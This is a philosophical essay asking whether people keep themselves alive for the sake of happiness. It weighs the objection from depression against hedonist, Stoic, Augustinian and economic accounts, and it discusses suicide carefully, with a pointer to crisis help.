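# Does the desire for happiness explain why people keep themselves alive? The claim and the objection from depression

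## What does it mean to say that people stay alive in order to be happy?

Many philosophers and some scientists have argued that people keep themselves alive because they want to be happy and only the living can be happy. This explanation applies psychological hedonism, the wider doctrine that only pleasure and pain motivate people. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the doctrine its best-known wording in the 1780s, when he called pain and pleasure the "two sovereign masters" of mankind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such explanations had their heyday in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, among economists and psychologists as well as philosophers. One objection from psychiatry is that some people with severe depression have lost their happiness but still protect their lives, while others stop protecting them, and some die by suicide.

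A reader who has thoughts of suicide should contact a local crisis line or emergency service. Such crises usually pass and can be treated.

A woman with severe depression might step back from a kerb when a car passes close by, even though she has enjoyed nothing for months and expects to enjoy nothing again. Her body may react before she has any thought, or she may step back out of habit. She may still want to live, though she could not say what for, or she may simply not want to be hurt. These explanations fit different theories of why people stay alive, and the explanation that she wants to be happy is harder to apply to her than it first appears.

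### Reflex, habit and choice

Self-preservation is whatever an organism does that keeps it alive. In people it happens at three levels: reflex, habit and deliberate choice. A reflex needs neither learning nor a goal, as when the leg pulls back from a sharp object or the eye shuts when an insect flies at it. A habit is learned, but after that the situation triggers it, whether or not the person still values the result. To test for habit in animals, researchers feed them until they are full and then see whether they still press a lever for food. An animal that presses as much as before is acting from habit. In a deliberate choice, a person predicts what will happen and acts on the prediction, as when she sees a doctor about a lump or asks a friend to stay the night.

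We can't tell which of the three levels an action belongs to just by watching it. A step back from a car could belong to any of them, so the woman at the kerb may have shown nothing about what she wants. The strongest forms of the happiness claim (the claim that the desire for happiness, or the working of pleasure and pain, explains human self-preservation) concern choice, because a belief about future happiness can affect what people do only at that level.

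### Pleasure, mood and happiness

Hedonists use "pleasure" and "pain" broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* counts relief and tranquillity as pleasures, and boredom, dread and despair as pains. A woman standing at the kerb who expects no enjoyment from the rest of her life may still expect a collision to hurt, and avoiding pain is as much a hedonist motive as seeking pleasure. A counterexample to the hedonist claim must involve someone who expects neither enjoyment nor relief from staying alive but acts to stay alive anyway.

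A mood is a lasting background state of feeling. Grzankowski and Textor (2022) note that moods are usually distinguished from emotions by lasting longer and by being diffuse rather than specific. Someone can be low for weeks, but it is odd to speak of weeks of anger. A mood also affects what a person expects and attempts, so a low mood can make her expect less happiness in the future even though her circumstances have not changed.

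"Happiness" is the hardest of these words to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) distinguishes two senses of the word, a state of mind and a life that goes well for the person living it. Philosophers also disagree about what the state of mind is. Some identify it with a favourable balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, some with satisfaction with one's life as a whole, and others with a person's overall emotional condition. A person can be happy on one of these accounts and unhappy on another. An artist who suffers a great deal may be fully satisfied with her life, and a deeply distressed man may keep so busy that most of his hours are pleasant.

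From here on, happiness means either a lasting favourable balance of feeling or satisfaction with life. The difference matters when a study measures only one of them. If the suffering artist keeps herself alive, she is a problem for the view that people stay alive for pleasant feeling, but not for the view that they do so for life satisfaction. The "life that goes well" sense is too broad to test, because knowledge, achievement and friendship can all be part of such a life, and "people stay alive in order to be happy" then means little more than that people stay alive for the sake of things worth having.

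### Wanting to live, and wanting it for its own sake

According to the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. *Desire* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a rival theory, in which to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it does not. The rival theory ties desire to feeling by definition, so adopting it partly decides whether people stay alive in order to be happy before any evidence is considered. The action-based theory leaves open whether a person can want to live without expecting to enjoy it.

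A desire is instrumental if a person has it only because she believes that satisfying it will help satisfy another desire. It is ultimate if she wants the thing at least partly for its own sake. Most people's desire for a bus ticket, for example, is instrumental. A person can also want something for both reasons, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep if the child did badly. The desire to live could easily be like this. A man may want to live because he wants to see his daughter grow up and expects to enjoy it, and also want to live for its own sake. To find out whether his desire to live is ultimate, we would have to know whether any of it would remain if he came to believe that living served none of his other desires.

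### Four versions of the happiness claim

According to *inferential hedonism*, people want to live because they believe that life will bring them pleasure or spare them pain. The name comes from the philosopher of science Justin Garson, who uses it in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (2016) for the traditional doctrine that a person's only ultimate desires concern her own pleasure and pain. She wants everything else, from a warm meal to a friend's recovery, because she has inferred that it will lead to pleasure or form part of it. The wish to live is then instrumental, like the wish for a bus ticket.

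According to *reinforcement hedonism*, people may want to live for its own sake, but the desire persists only because it is associated with pleasure. Garson distinguishes what a desire is about from what keeps it going. The association can arise because satisfying the desire is pleasant or because merely imagining its satisfaction is. The person need not believe anything about the association, but if it were broken, she would soon lose the desire.

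Garson's example of revenge shows how inferential and reinforcement hedonism differ. A man badly wants revenge on someone who wronged him. He enjoys picturing it but knows he would probably not enjoy carrying it out. Inferential hedonism can't explain this desire, because on that view he could want revenge only if he believed that taking it would bring him pleasure. Reinforcement hedonism can explain it, because on that view the pleasure of picturing revenge sustains the desire, whatever he believes about the act.

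The same distinction leads to different predictions about survival. Suppose someone concludes that her life holds no more pleasure or relief. If inferential hedonism is true, her wish to live should disappear as soon as she is convinced, because it has lost its only support. If reinforcement hedonism is true, a wish that decades of enjoyment have strengthened could outlast the enjoyment for a while. How long is unclear, because Garson gives no time scale beyond "soon". A few weeks of joyless survival would hardly count against reinforcement hedonism, but many years would, at least if the person also took no pleasure in imagining a future.

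Garson rejects inferential hedonism and accepts reinforcement hedonism, but he treats the latter as an empirical conjecture. It would be in doubt if pleasure and the strengthening of desire were separate effects of one cause, such as dopamine signals in the brain. He also concedes that he cannot rule out other mechanisms that sustain desires without pleasure. This is a large concession in the case of survival, since a wish to live is the sort of desire that one might expect more than one mechanism to sustain.

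The evolutionary version of the claim is that natural selection built pleasure and pain because they helped animals stay alive. The neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson, for instance, holds that they tie an animal's goals to its bodily needs. This version explains where the capacities for pleasure and pain came from, but not what any living person believes or wants. It could be true of a species whose members never thought about happiness, so evidence for it is not by itself evidence for inferential hedonism, though some writers treat it as such.

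On the *deliberative version* of the claim, people weigh the happiness they expect when they ask themselves whether to go on living. This is narrower than inferential hedonism because it covers only the occasions when someone asks the question. It also lets them weigh other things, such as a promise or a dependent child. The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire* argues that feeling plays a part in nearly every decision and that the standard belief-and-desire model overlooks it. But a feeling can influence a decision without being what the decision is about. A mother who dreads leaving her children may be deciding for their sake.

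### What depression is

Depression is not the same as being unhappy. The WHO's *Depression* distinguishes it from ordinary changes of mood by its length and persistence. Stein, Szatmari and colleagues (2020), in *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11*, set out the criteria in the current edition of the WHO's International Classification of Diseases. A depressive episode requires at least five of these ten symptoms, most of the day and nearly every day, for at least two weeks:

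- depressed mood
- markedly diminished interest or pleasure in activities
- poor concentration or marked indecisiveness
- beliefs of low self-worth, or excessive guilt
- hopelessness about the future
- recurrent thoughts of death, suicidal ideation or evidence of a suicide attempt
- disrupted or excessive sleep
- significant changes in appetite or weight
- agitation or slowing of movement
- reduced energy or fatigue

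At least one of the five symptoms must be depressed mood or diminished interest or pleasure. The symptoms must also significantly impair the person's functioning, and another illness, a drug or bereavement must not explain them better. According to *Burnout or Depression?*, which compares the two systems, the American manual, DSM-5-TR, also requires at least five symptoms, but its list of nine omits hopelessness. Härter and Schneider (2025) explain in *Affective disorders* that clinicians grade an episode as mild, moderate or severe by the intensity of the symptoms and the degree of impairment. *Psychometric Validation of the German International Depression Questionnaire* reports that about 280 million people, or 3.8% of the world's population, had depression in 2019.

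Most episodes of depression end. According to the MSD Manual's *Depression* (2025), an untreated episode usually lasts about six months, though some last two years or more. The Cleveland Clinic describes depression as treatable with therapy, medication or both. Relapse is still common, and Härter and Schneider estimate that 55–65% of patients have several episodes over their lives.

Anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure, is the symptom that matters most to the happiness claim. A patient can lose one without the other. One patient has no desire to cook but enjoys a meal her sister makes for her. Another still goes to concerts but no longer enjoys the music. Both can meet the criterion, although the first has lost wanting and the second has lost liking.

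Two features of the ICD-11 checklist are reasons for caution in drawing conclusions about happiness and survival from depressed people. First, anhedonia is not required, since depressed mood can serve as the core symptom instead. The rule allows 545 combinations of symptoms, and 163 of them do not include anhedonia, though some combinations will be far more common among patients than others. Second, thoughts of death are themselves on the list, so some of the connection between depression and suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life) comes from the definition and is not evidence about what unhappiness does.

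Philosophers also disagree about what severe depression does to desire. *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires* (2017) argues that very severe depression can leave a person with no desires. *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire* (Yu 2025) replies that even people whose depression has left them without feeling plausibly still have desires. A first-person account supports Yu, at least for one case, in *Depression and the Good* (Blog of the APA, 2023), where the writer desperately wanted to get out of bed but couldn't. Low mood can make a desire less likely to lead to action without weakening the desire itself. If that is the usual pattern, the woman at the kerb may well want to live, even if she does little about it on most days. If she has no desires left, her step must have been reflex or habit.

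### The depression objection

The objection can be set out as an argument:

1. If the desire for happiness, or the working of pleasure and pain, explains human self-preservation, then self-preservation follows happiness reliably. It lapses when people lose both happiness and the hope of it, and it holds for as long as they want to be happy.
2. Severe depression can take away happiness and the hope of it while the person still wants to be happy.
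3. Many people in this condition go on protecting their lives.
4. Some people in this condition stop protecting their lives, and some of them die by suicide.
5. So self-preservation does not follow happiness reliably.
6. Therefore neither the desire for happiness nor the working of pleasure and pain explains human self-preservation.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is weak. The premise contains two predictions that conflict in the case under discussion, where someone wants happiness but has no hope of it. One prediction is that she will stop protecting her life because she has no hope, and the other is that she will continue because she still wants happiness. Whatever she does counts against the happiness claim, so the test is unfair. An inferential hedonist would make only the prediction about hope, since on that view a desire for happiness supports staying alive only in someone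 who believes that staying alive will help her become happy.

"Reliably" also needs a limit. A hedonist may claim that pleasure and pain govern every human motive or only that they predominate, and a few exceptions would refute only the first claim. Similarly, some moral philosophers argue that moral judgments cannot motivate by themselves, because depressed people sometimes make them without being motivated. *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression* answers that this argument relies on a general assumption about motivational states that also creates problems for desires. Depression may interfere with a connection that works in everyone else.

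Unhappy people who keep protecting their lives are therefore evidence about a different version of the claim than depressed people who stop doing so.

The people who go on living are mainly a problem for inferential hedonism. Philosophers often cite a dying woman who fights to stay alive though she fully understands that she has much pain and little or no pleasure left. Hedonists reply that she must really believe some pleasure is left. They can always say this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, but that is no reason to think it true. Still, the evidence against hedonism is weaker than the example suggests. Garson knew of no well-documented case of a person who strongly wanted something while believing it would bring no pleasure. Someone who says she has nothing to look forward to may still expect a little relief on some mornings, and a researcher would have to rule that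 out, along with reflex and habit, before treating her survival as evidence against the view.

The people who stop seem at first to support inferential hedonism and the deliberative version, which both imply that a person who sees no happiness ahead will care less about living. They are harder for the evolutionary version to explain, because a system that supposedly exists to protect life has failed to do so. But stopping takes more than one form. A man who no longer cooks or answers the door may have lost his desire for food and company without wanting to die. Another may think about suicide every day and still keep his doctor's appointments. Anhedonia could explain the first man's neglect, but it does not obviously explain the second man's thoughts, and most people who have such thoughts never act on them.

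## Do we want to live only for the sake of happiness?

Most people want to live and also want to be happy, but this alone doesn't show that they want to live for the sake of happiness. Inferential hedonists need an argument to connect the two desires. Ancient hedonists looked for one in the behaviour of newborn infants. Several later writers argued from the fact that people sometimes give up their lives, and others have argued that a theory with a single motive is simpler than its rivals. In 1974 two economists expressed a version of the claim as an equation that researchers could test against death rates.

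### What newborns seek

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, held that pleasure is the goal of life. In Cicero's dialogue *On Ends*, an Epicurean defends this view by pointing to the newly born:

1. Every animal seeks pleasure and shuns pain from birth, before anyone has taught it to.
2. Whatever an animal seeks before any teaching is what its nature aims at.
3. So human nature aims at pleasure and at freedom from pain.

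The Epicureans used this argument mainly to show what is good. It supports a conclusion about survival only if people never come to want anything else for its own sake as they grow up, which is doubtful. A child who first practises the piano to please her father may end up loving music, and she could come to love being alive in a similar way.

It's also unclear what newborns are seeking. A hungry baby cries, and stops when her mother feeds her. She may want a pleasant feeling, or just milk. She may have no aim at all, since newborns turn towards a touch on the cheek and suck by reflex. The Stoics thought she was trying to preserve herself. Whichever is right, a newborn can't believe that staying alive will make her happy later, so she can't be an example of inferential hedonism. At most, her behaviour supports the evolutionary version of the claim.

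### Pascal: one desire behind opposite acts

The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal, in *Pensées* (2020 translation), wrote that all people seek happiness and that there are no exceptions. One man goes to war and another avoids it, but the same desire drives both of them, and only their beliefs differ. Pascal extended this even to people who die by suicide. Applied to survival, his argument runs:

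1. The will never takes a step towards anything except happiness.
2. People who choose to go on living and people who choose to end their lives are both exercising their will.
3. So both are seeking happiness.

The example of the two men is a good one because it shows how a single desire can lead to opposite actions. If Pascal is right, suicide is not a counterexample to the happiness claim. But if choosing to live and choosing to die both fit the claim, we can't test it by seeing which one a person chooses. We would need separate evidence about what she believed would make her happy, and Pascal offers none. It is also unclear whether any evidence could count against a claim of this kind.

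The meaning of "happiness" also shifts during the argument. A person in despair who thinks about suicide usually wants her suffering to stop and doesn't expect to be happy afterwards. Relief from pain is a hedonist motive, but it isn't happiness. So the argument applies to suicide only if "seeking happiness" includes escaping pain, and then it no longer shows that people live in order to be happy.

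Pascal used the claim to argue for religion. He said that kings and subjects, the old and the young, the healthy and the sick all complain that they haven't found happiness. He inferred that human beings once had a true happiness and lost it, and that only God can fill the gap. The inference depends on everyone wanting happiness, which may be why he allowed no exceptions. He disapproved of suicide, describing it as contrary to God, reason and nature.

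His explanation of why people keep trying is more useful here. Each new situation differs a little from the last, so people keep hoping that this time they will succeed. If that is right, someone can be unhappy for decades and still be living for the sake of happiness, because the hope keeps coming back. Long unhappiness would then be weak evidence against inferential hedonism unless the person had also lost hope.

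### Leopardi's two dialogues

The most direct statement of the claim comes from the Italian poet and philosopher Giacomo Leopardi (1798–1837), who was ill for most of his life. In one of the dialogues that Leopardi, in *Essays and Dialogues*, wrote on human unhappiness, a Natural Philosopher announces that he has discovered the art of long life. A Metaphysician advises him to bury his book until someone discovers the art of living happily. The Natural Philosopher protests that life is good in itself and that everyone naturally loves it. The Metaphysician answers that people love their lives only as the "instrument or subject" of their happiness. Life is the instrument of happiness because it is a means to it, and the subject because only a living person can be happy. His argument is this:

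1. If people naturally loved life for itself, nobody would wish for death or die by suicide.
2. Some people do wish for death, and some die by suicide.
3. So people do not naturally love life for itself.
4. People love nothing except their own happiness.
5. So they love life only for the sake of happiness.

The first step is too strong. A man can love his home town for its own sake and still leave it during a famine. His leaving shows that something outweighed his love, or that he was too frightened to think about it, but not that he never loved the town. Similarly, a person may love life for its own sake and still wish for death during great pain or illness. The Metaphysician's test would also rule out loving happiness for its own sake, since people sometimes give up happiness too. For example, a daughter may spend ten unhappy years caring for her father. The Metaphysician could answer that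 she must have expected to be even less happy if she left him, but that assumes what he is trying to prove.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, and suicide doesn't support that step. If nobody loved life for itself, people might still want to live in order to finish a book, see a grandchild or keep a promise, and they might want those things for their own sake. People could love things other than happiness even if, as The Metaphysician says, the love of happiness is innate in every living being.

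He says people think they love life because they mistake their love of happiness for a love of life, just as we take colours to be qualities of objects when they are really qualities of light. This would explain the illusion if there were one, but it gives us no reason to believe there is. Moreover, love that starts with one thing can really pass to another. Misers often begin by wanting money for what it will buy and end up wanting the money itself. If people come to love life in this way, their love of it is real, even though it began as a love of happiness.

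Later in the dialogue the two men discuss a people said to have dropped a white stone into a quiver for every happy day and a black stone for every unhappy one. The Metaphysician would like to take the stones for all his remaining days and throw away the black ones, even if very few white ones were left. The Natural Philosopher replies that many people, himself included, would be glad to have more black stones, because they dread the last one as the blackest of all. This objection is better than his opening remark that life is good in itself, because it describes people who want more days without expecting to enjoy them. The Metaphysician has also just admitted that he too would choose life over death, although he thinks human life is inseparable from unhappiness and his theory gives him no reason for that choice.

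A hedonist could answer that dread is unpleasant and that these people are only trying to avoid it. But they dread death, and if they only wanted to stop feeling dread, a calming drug would do as well as a longer life. Most of them would presumably not accept the drug as a substitute.

Leopardi returned to the question of dread in *Dialogue Between Plotinus and Porphyry*, whose speakers are two philosophers of the third century AD. Plotinus sees that his pupil Porphyry is sad and withdrawn, fears he is thinking of suicide, and asks him to talk about it. Among other things, Plotinus argues that we fear and shun death by instinct, "even in spite of ourselves", and that animals struggle against it even when they are suffering most. If he is right, at least part of self-preservation doesn't depend on estimates of future happiness.

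Porphyry replies that nature has given people both a love of life and a love of happiness, and that the love of happiness is much stronger. He then asks what purpose anyone has in shunning death, if not well-being. These two replies conflict. If the love of happiness is stronger than the love of life, then people do have a love of life, and the Metaphysician was wrong. With his question, Porphyry tries to reduce the love of life to a means to well-being. But an instinct can serve a purpose that the person who has it never thinks of. Blinking protects people's sight, but they don't blink in order to see better. A horror of death might likewise promote well-being on the whole without the frightened person aiming at it.

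Plotinus ends by appealing to experience. He tells his pupil Porphyry that despair and disgust with life do not last long, because the state of the body keeps changing, and that life often becomes dear again and new hopes appear for no special reason. He reminds Porphyry of the friends who love him and asks him to go on living: "Let us live, dear Porphyrius, and console each other." The historical Porphyry recorded that Plotinus had once talked to him in this way, attributing his thoughts of suicide to a melancholy illness and telling him to have a change of air. Porphyry lived until about 305, some 35 years after Plotinus's death.

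This part of the dialogue counts against the Metaphysician's use of suicide as evidence. He treated the wish for death as a sign of what people love by nature. If the wish often passes when a person's health or mood improves, though she has learned nothing new about her prospects, then it reflects a temporary state rather than what she has valued all along.

### Hume and the horror of death

The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) tried to explain both why people hold on to life and why some give it up. The economist Gary Becker and the judge Richard Posner quote his essay on suicide, which he left unpublished during his lifetime for fear of offending the Church. As Becker and Posner (2004), in *Suicide*, report it, Hume believed that nobody ever gave up life while it was worth having, and he gave our natural horror of death as the reason. The argument seems to be:

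1. People have a natural horror of death, and small motives can't overcome it.
2. So anyone who gives up life must have found it no longer worth having.
3. So people keep their lives for as long as they are worth having.

If "worth having" refers to how a life really is, Hume's claim is almost certainly false, because a depressed person can be convinced that her life is worthless when it isn't, and can think differently once she recovers. The claim is more plausible if it refers to how a life looks to the person living it, but it still assumes that every suicide follows a judgement about life as a whole, which someone in a sudden crisis may never have made.

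Hume also shouldn't be counted as a hedonist. A life can seem worth having because of the people in it or the work still to do. In other writings, Hume listed desires that aim at something other than one's own pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they included hunger and thirst, the passions for fame, power and vengeance, and the desire for another person's good. He was extending a 1729 argument by the English bishop Joseph Butler, who had used the desires for esteem, love and knowledge as examples. Inferential hedonists can still reply that people want these things only for the pleasure they expect from them, but the examples give us no reason to accept that.

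The horror of death is a bigger problem for the happiness claim. Hume needs it to explain why people don't give up their lives lightly, but if it is strong enough, it will also keep people alive who think their lives are not worth having. It would then be a motive for survival besides happiness. Becker and Posner argue that we don't need the horror of death to explain why unhappy people stay alive. Nobody knows how happy she will be in the future, death is final, and bad periods often end. Someone who is miserable now therefore has a reason to wait even if she doesn't fear death, and this reason becomes stronger the more uncertain her future is.

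Hope that life will improve and horror of death would each keep an unhappy person alive, so we can't tell which is at work just because so many unhappy people go on living. If a person is certain that nothing will improve, we would expect her to lose the wish to live if only hope had kept her alive, but to go on living if she has a horror of death.

### Is one motive simpler?

Some hedonists argue from the form of their theory and not from any particular case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument of this kind:

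1. Pleasure sometimes motivates people.
2. We can describe every other case of motivation as a search for pleasure too.
3. The more unified a theory of motivation is, the better, and this theory is the most unified.
4. So pleasure is what always motivates people.

Unity is a merit in a theory. Other things being equal, a doctor who can explain six symptoms by one disease has a better diagnosis than a doctor who needs three. But a theory also has to fit the cases. The human mind takes an interest in an enormous variety of things, from gossip to the far future, so it would be surprising if all our desires had a single object.

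The argument works just as well for rival theories. People sometimes act to survive, and with some ingenuity we can describe everything else they do as a means of survival. We can say that they eat because food keeps them alive, make friends because friends protect them, and listen to music because it calms them and calm people live longer. A theory on which survival is the only motive is as unified as hedonism. So is a theory on which people always act to improve themselves, to look after those close to them or to live with integrity. At most one of these theories can be true, so unity isn't enough to establish any of them.

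To choose between these theories, we have to see which cases each explains well. The survival theory poorly explains suicide and the soldier who gives his life to save his comrades. Hedonism explains suicide better if it counts relief as a form of pleasure, but it doesn't explain the soldier well either, or the people in the dialogue who would accept more unhappy days. A theory with two or more basic motives is less simple, but it doesn't have to explain away any of these cases.

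### The economists' equation

Hamermesh and Soss (1974), in *An Economic Theory of Suicide*, tried to explain why suicide rates differ between groups and over time. Their model is a hypothesis about populations and not a method for making decisions. Nobody can measure its terms for her own life, and depression distorts the very expectations it relies on. As Marcotte, in *The economics of suicide, revisited*, sets it out, the main term is:

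Z(a, I) = ∫ₐᵈ e^(−r(m − a)) · U[C(m, I) − K(m)] · P(m) dm

Z is the value that a person of age *a* expects from the rest of her life. The other symbols are:

- *I*, the income she could spend on consumption
- *m*, each age from her present age *a* up to *d*, the longest she could live
- *C*, what she consumes at age *m*, which depends on her income
- *K*, what it costs her to keep herself alive at that age
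- *U*, the utility, or benefit to her, of what is left after that cost
- *P*, her chance of living to age *m*, given that she has reached age *a*
- *r*, the rate at which she discounts the future, so that distant years count for less than near ones

The integral sign means we add up the discounted benefit of all these years, each weighted by her chance of living to see it.

Hamermesh and Soss then add a second term, *b*, for a person's taste for living, which varies between people. In their model, people go on living as long as Z + *b* is above zero. Marcotte instead uses a critical threshold that Z must stay above. The two approaches are nearly equivalent, because someone with a stronger taste for living has a lower threshold.

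The second term is a large concession to the opponents of the happiness claim. If people valued life only for the benefits they expected from it, Z would be enough. With *b* in the equation, two people with identical prospects can differ in how strongly they want to live, and someone who expects more bad than good from her remaining years can still want to live them. The Metaphysician said that there were no such people. A hedonist might reply that *b* is a kind of pleasure, perhaps the enjoyment of being alive, but any enjoyment a person expects should already be part of *U*. That leaves *b* as an attachment to life, or an aversion to suicide, that doesn't come from expected benefits.

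Even Z may not measure happiness. In the equation, utility depends on consumption, and economists often use "utility" to mean whatever people prefer, whether or not it makes them feel good. Case and Deaton (2017), in *Suicide, Age, and Well-Being*, treat it as an open question whether the utility in such models matches the well-being people report in surveys. Becker and Posner let utility include concern for a husband, wife or child. A father who stays alive for his children's sake therefore fits the model, even though his case doesn't show that people live for their own happiness.

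The model predicts that suicide rates fall as income rises, because income raises Z. Marcotte reports that most studies found this, and that rates also rise with unemployment. But the studies he reviews compared whole regions or periods and counted only deaths. He cites an estimate of 17 suicide attempts for every death, so those studies left out the great majority of people who attempt suicide, because they survive. He also accepts that much suicidal behaviour comes from psychiatric illness, to which a theory of rational choice does not apply.

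Hamermesh and Soss also expected suicide rates to rise with age. Becker and Posner point out that this doesn't follow from the model. Someone can expect little total happiness over the rest of their life but still have good years coming soon, and people with the best prospects make up a growing share of those who survive into old age. Smith (2019), in *It is Time to Kill the Economic Theory of Suicide*, calls the prediction wrong and the model fundamentally flawed.

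American figures for 2013 give the prediction mixed support. Case and Deaton found that the suicide rate among men rose from 23.4 per 100,000 at ages 25–34 to 30.4 at 55 and over. Among women it was highest in middle age, at 8.7, and close to 6 in the younger and older groups. Men and women both rated their lives lowest in middle age, so only among women was suicide most common at the age when life satisfaction was lowest. The gap between the sexes is harder to explain by happiness. Men were almost four times as likely to die by suicide, although women rated their lives only slightly higher and reported more stress, worry and physical pain. We could fit the model to these figures by giving women a stronger taste for living, but then *b* would explain the difference, not expected happiness.

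The best evidence that expectations matter comes from Italian prisons. Italy's parliament sometimes debates collective pardons, which can free large numbers of prisoners, and inmates follow the news closely. *Rationalizable Suicides* (Campaniello, Diasakos and Mastrobuoni, 2015) examines these proposals between 2002 and 2015. Each additional proposal was followed by about 10% fewer suicides over the next two to three months. The proposals changed what inmates could hope for but not their daily lives. Suicides did not fall before a proposal was made, which suggests that the news itself made the difference. This fits the view that people are more likely to keep themselves alive when they expect something better. But a prisoner who hopes to go home may be looking forward to being happy there, or he may want his freedom and his family for their own sake.

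## Does the wish to live come before the wish for happiness?

Some philosophers hold that people want to live before they want to be happy, and that pleasure either follows from this attachment to life or has little to do with it. On this view, a person who has lost all pleasure may still want to live. Its defenders disagree about how strongly she would want to live and what could weaken that wish.

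### The infant and the tortoise

The Stoics, who were the main rivals of the Epicureans, drew the opposite lesson from newborns. Cicero's *De Finibus* (1931 translation), the same dialogue in which an Epicurean argues that every animal seeks pleasure from birth, also has a Stoic speaker, Cato. His argument is this:

1. Infants want what is good for their health, and reject what is bad for it, before they have ever felt pleasure or pain.
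2. They could not do this unless they cared about their own constitution, the make-up of their body and mind, and feared its destruction.
3. So a creature's first impulse is to preserve itself, and pleasure is not among the first things it wants.

Cato had no way of knowing that the first step is true. By the time a newborn turns to the breast, she may already have felt cold, pressure or warmth. He also says he fears immoral consequences would follow if nature had put pleasure first. That fear may explain why he liked the conclusion, but it is not evidence about infants.

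The Stoics accepted that animals feel pleasure but thought it was a by-product. Klein's *The Stoic Argument from Oikeiōsis* quotes a summary of their theory by the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius. According to this summary, pleasure arises, if at all, only after a creature has found what suits its constitution, in the way that animals frolic and plants bloom. A plant takes in what it needs without feeling anything, and the Stoics thought that some processes in the human body work the same way. But even if they were right about the first impulse, pleasure could soon become a goal. A baby might suck from an inborn impulse on her first day and, a week later, because milk tastes sweet.

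In *On Instinct in Animals*, the 121st of his letters to Lucilius, the Roman Stoic Seneca answers an objector who thinks that animals use their limbs skilfully only because clumsy movements hurt. Seneca describes a child learning to stand who keeps falling, crying and getting up again, although staying on the floor would hurt less. He also describes a tortoise on its back, which he says feels no suffering but twists and rocks until it is on its feet again. If both descriptions are accurate, this kind of effort can continue despite pain and can start without it.

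An Epicurean can answer each example. Epicureans accept that people will put up with pain for a greater pleasure, and a child who stands for three seconds often looks delighted. That delight may be why he gets up again. Seneca couldn't know what the tortoise felt, but he calls it restless and says it misses its natural condition, and hedonists count restlessness as a kind of pain. The child is the better example for the Stoics, because he starts trying to stand before he has succeeded, so he can't yet know that he will enjoy it. Still, it isn't obvious that his urge to stand is a wish to stay alive.

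A writer for Big Think takes the Epicurean side, saying he has never met a self-preserving infant. A newborn left alone would soon die, but her crying brings someone to feed her, so it counts as self-preservation, whatever her aim.

Seneca's remarks on birds are harder for the Epicureans to answer. He writes that chicks fear cats but not dogs, and that a hen runs from a hawk but not from a peacock, which is much bigger. They do this before any cat or hawk has hurt them, so they can't have learned it from pain. A hedonist can still say that fear is unpleasant and the hen runs to stop feeling it. That would explain why she runs, but something inborn would still have to explain why she fears hawks in particular.

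Seneca also argues that care for oneself must come first because people seek pleasure and avoid pain on their own behalf. This doesn't follow, because someone can want a comfortable evening for herself without wanting to be alive in ten years.

The Stoic theory predicts that a person who has lost all pleasure will go on protecting her life, because the impulse to do so never depended on pleasure. It is less clear whether the prediction covers adults, and Klein describes a long dispute among scholars about this. Some think the first impulse still governs a fully rational adult, who now preserves herself as a reasoning being and not just as an animal. Others, including Michael Frede, think reason replaces it. Frede holds that the ideal Stoic would not even prefer her own survival to another person's.

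In discussing deliberate choice, the Stoics also separated the question of whether to live from the question of whether one is happy. Cicero reports their view that even miserable people should stay alive if they have enough of the things that accord with nature, such as health and sound senses. "Miserable" here means lacking in virtue, so the passage isn't about depression. The Stoics also used this standard to defend some suicides, and it is no guide for anyone in a crisis.

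### Would the wretched choose to exist?

In *City of God*, Augustine (354–430), a North African bishop, imagined offering the most wretched people a choice between living for ever in the same misery and ceasing to exist. He was sure they would joyfully choose to live. As evidence, he said that such people fear death and, when they know they are dying, beg to live a little longer in the same condition. He added that all animals avoid death, and that even plants send down roots to keep themselves alive.

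This is close to Stoicism, and Byers, in *Augustine's Debt to Stoicism in the Confessions*, shows that the Stoics influenced Augustine, who had read Seneca and Cicero. As a young man he leaned towards Epicurus's view that pleasure is the natural goal, but he later called self-preservation a "law of nature" and treated pleasure as something that accompanies health.

Augustine's evidence doesn't match his thought experiment, though. A beggar who pleads for another year may hope that it will be better. The offer of endless misery removes that hope, and nobody has ever faced such a choice. His first sentence can also be read in the hedonist's favor, since it says that existing is "by some natural spell so pleasant" that even the wretched don't want to perish. If merely existing is pleasant, the wretched still have some pleasure, and they may want to stay alive for that.

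In an earlier work, *On Free Choice of the Will*, Augustine argues with an imaginary opponent who says he would rather not exist than be unhappy. Augustine replies that the man is lying, since he is unhappy now and still wants to exist. The opponent then gives a better answer, that he is unwilling to die only because he fears being even more unhappy after death. This is a hedonist motive, and it would explain the behaviour of everyone in Augustine's time who believed in hell. Augustine replies that God is just and will not make anyone unhappier than he deserves, but this doesn't show that the man has misdescribed his own motive.

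Augustine also had to explain why some people wish to die. He thought that they really wish for peace. They find their troubles unbearable and want rest, but only someone who exists can rest. In his view, their feeling is sound, but they are wrong that death would satisfy it. He supported this by arguing that nobody can choose not to exist, because not existing is nothing, and to choose nothing is not to choose.

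Augustine's logical argument is weak. *Whether the damned by right and deliberate reason would wish not to be*, an article in the supplement to Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologica*, argues that people cannot want non-existence in itself but can want it as an end to misery, because being free of an evil is a kind of good. The article concerns souls in hell, whose misery never ends, whereas most episodes of depression do. Augustine's observation about peace still holds without his logical argument. If a person who wishes to die mainly wants her suffering to stop, treatment or a change in her life can give her what she wants, and her wish to live may never have gone away.

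### Joy as a rise in power

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677) tried to derive the attachment to life from the nature of things in general. In his *Ethics* he argues roughly as follows:

1. Only an external cause can destroy a thing.
2. So nothing in a thing's own nature tends to destroy it.
3. So each thing, as far as it can, strives to persevere in its being.

In people, this striving is desire. Spinoza defines joy as a passage to greater perfection, meaning a greater power to act and think, and sadness as a passage to lesser perfection. A man recovering from a fever feels joy as his strength returns. Spinoza holds that people judge things good because they already want them, so the man's desire to recover comes before his judgment that recovery is good.

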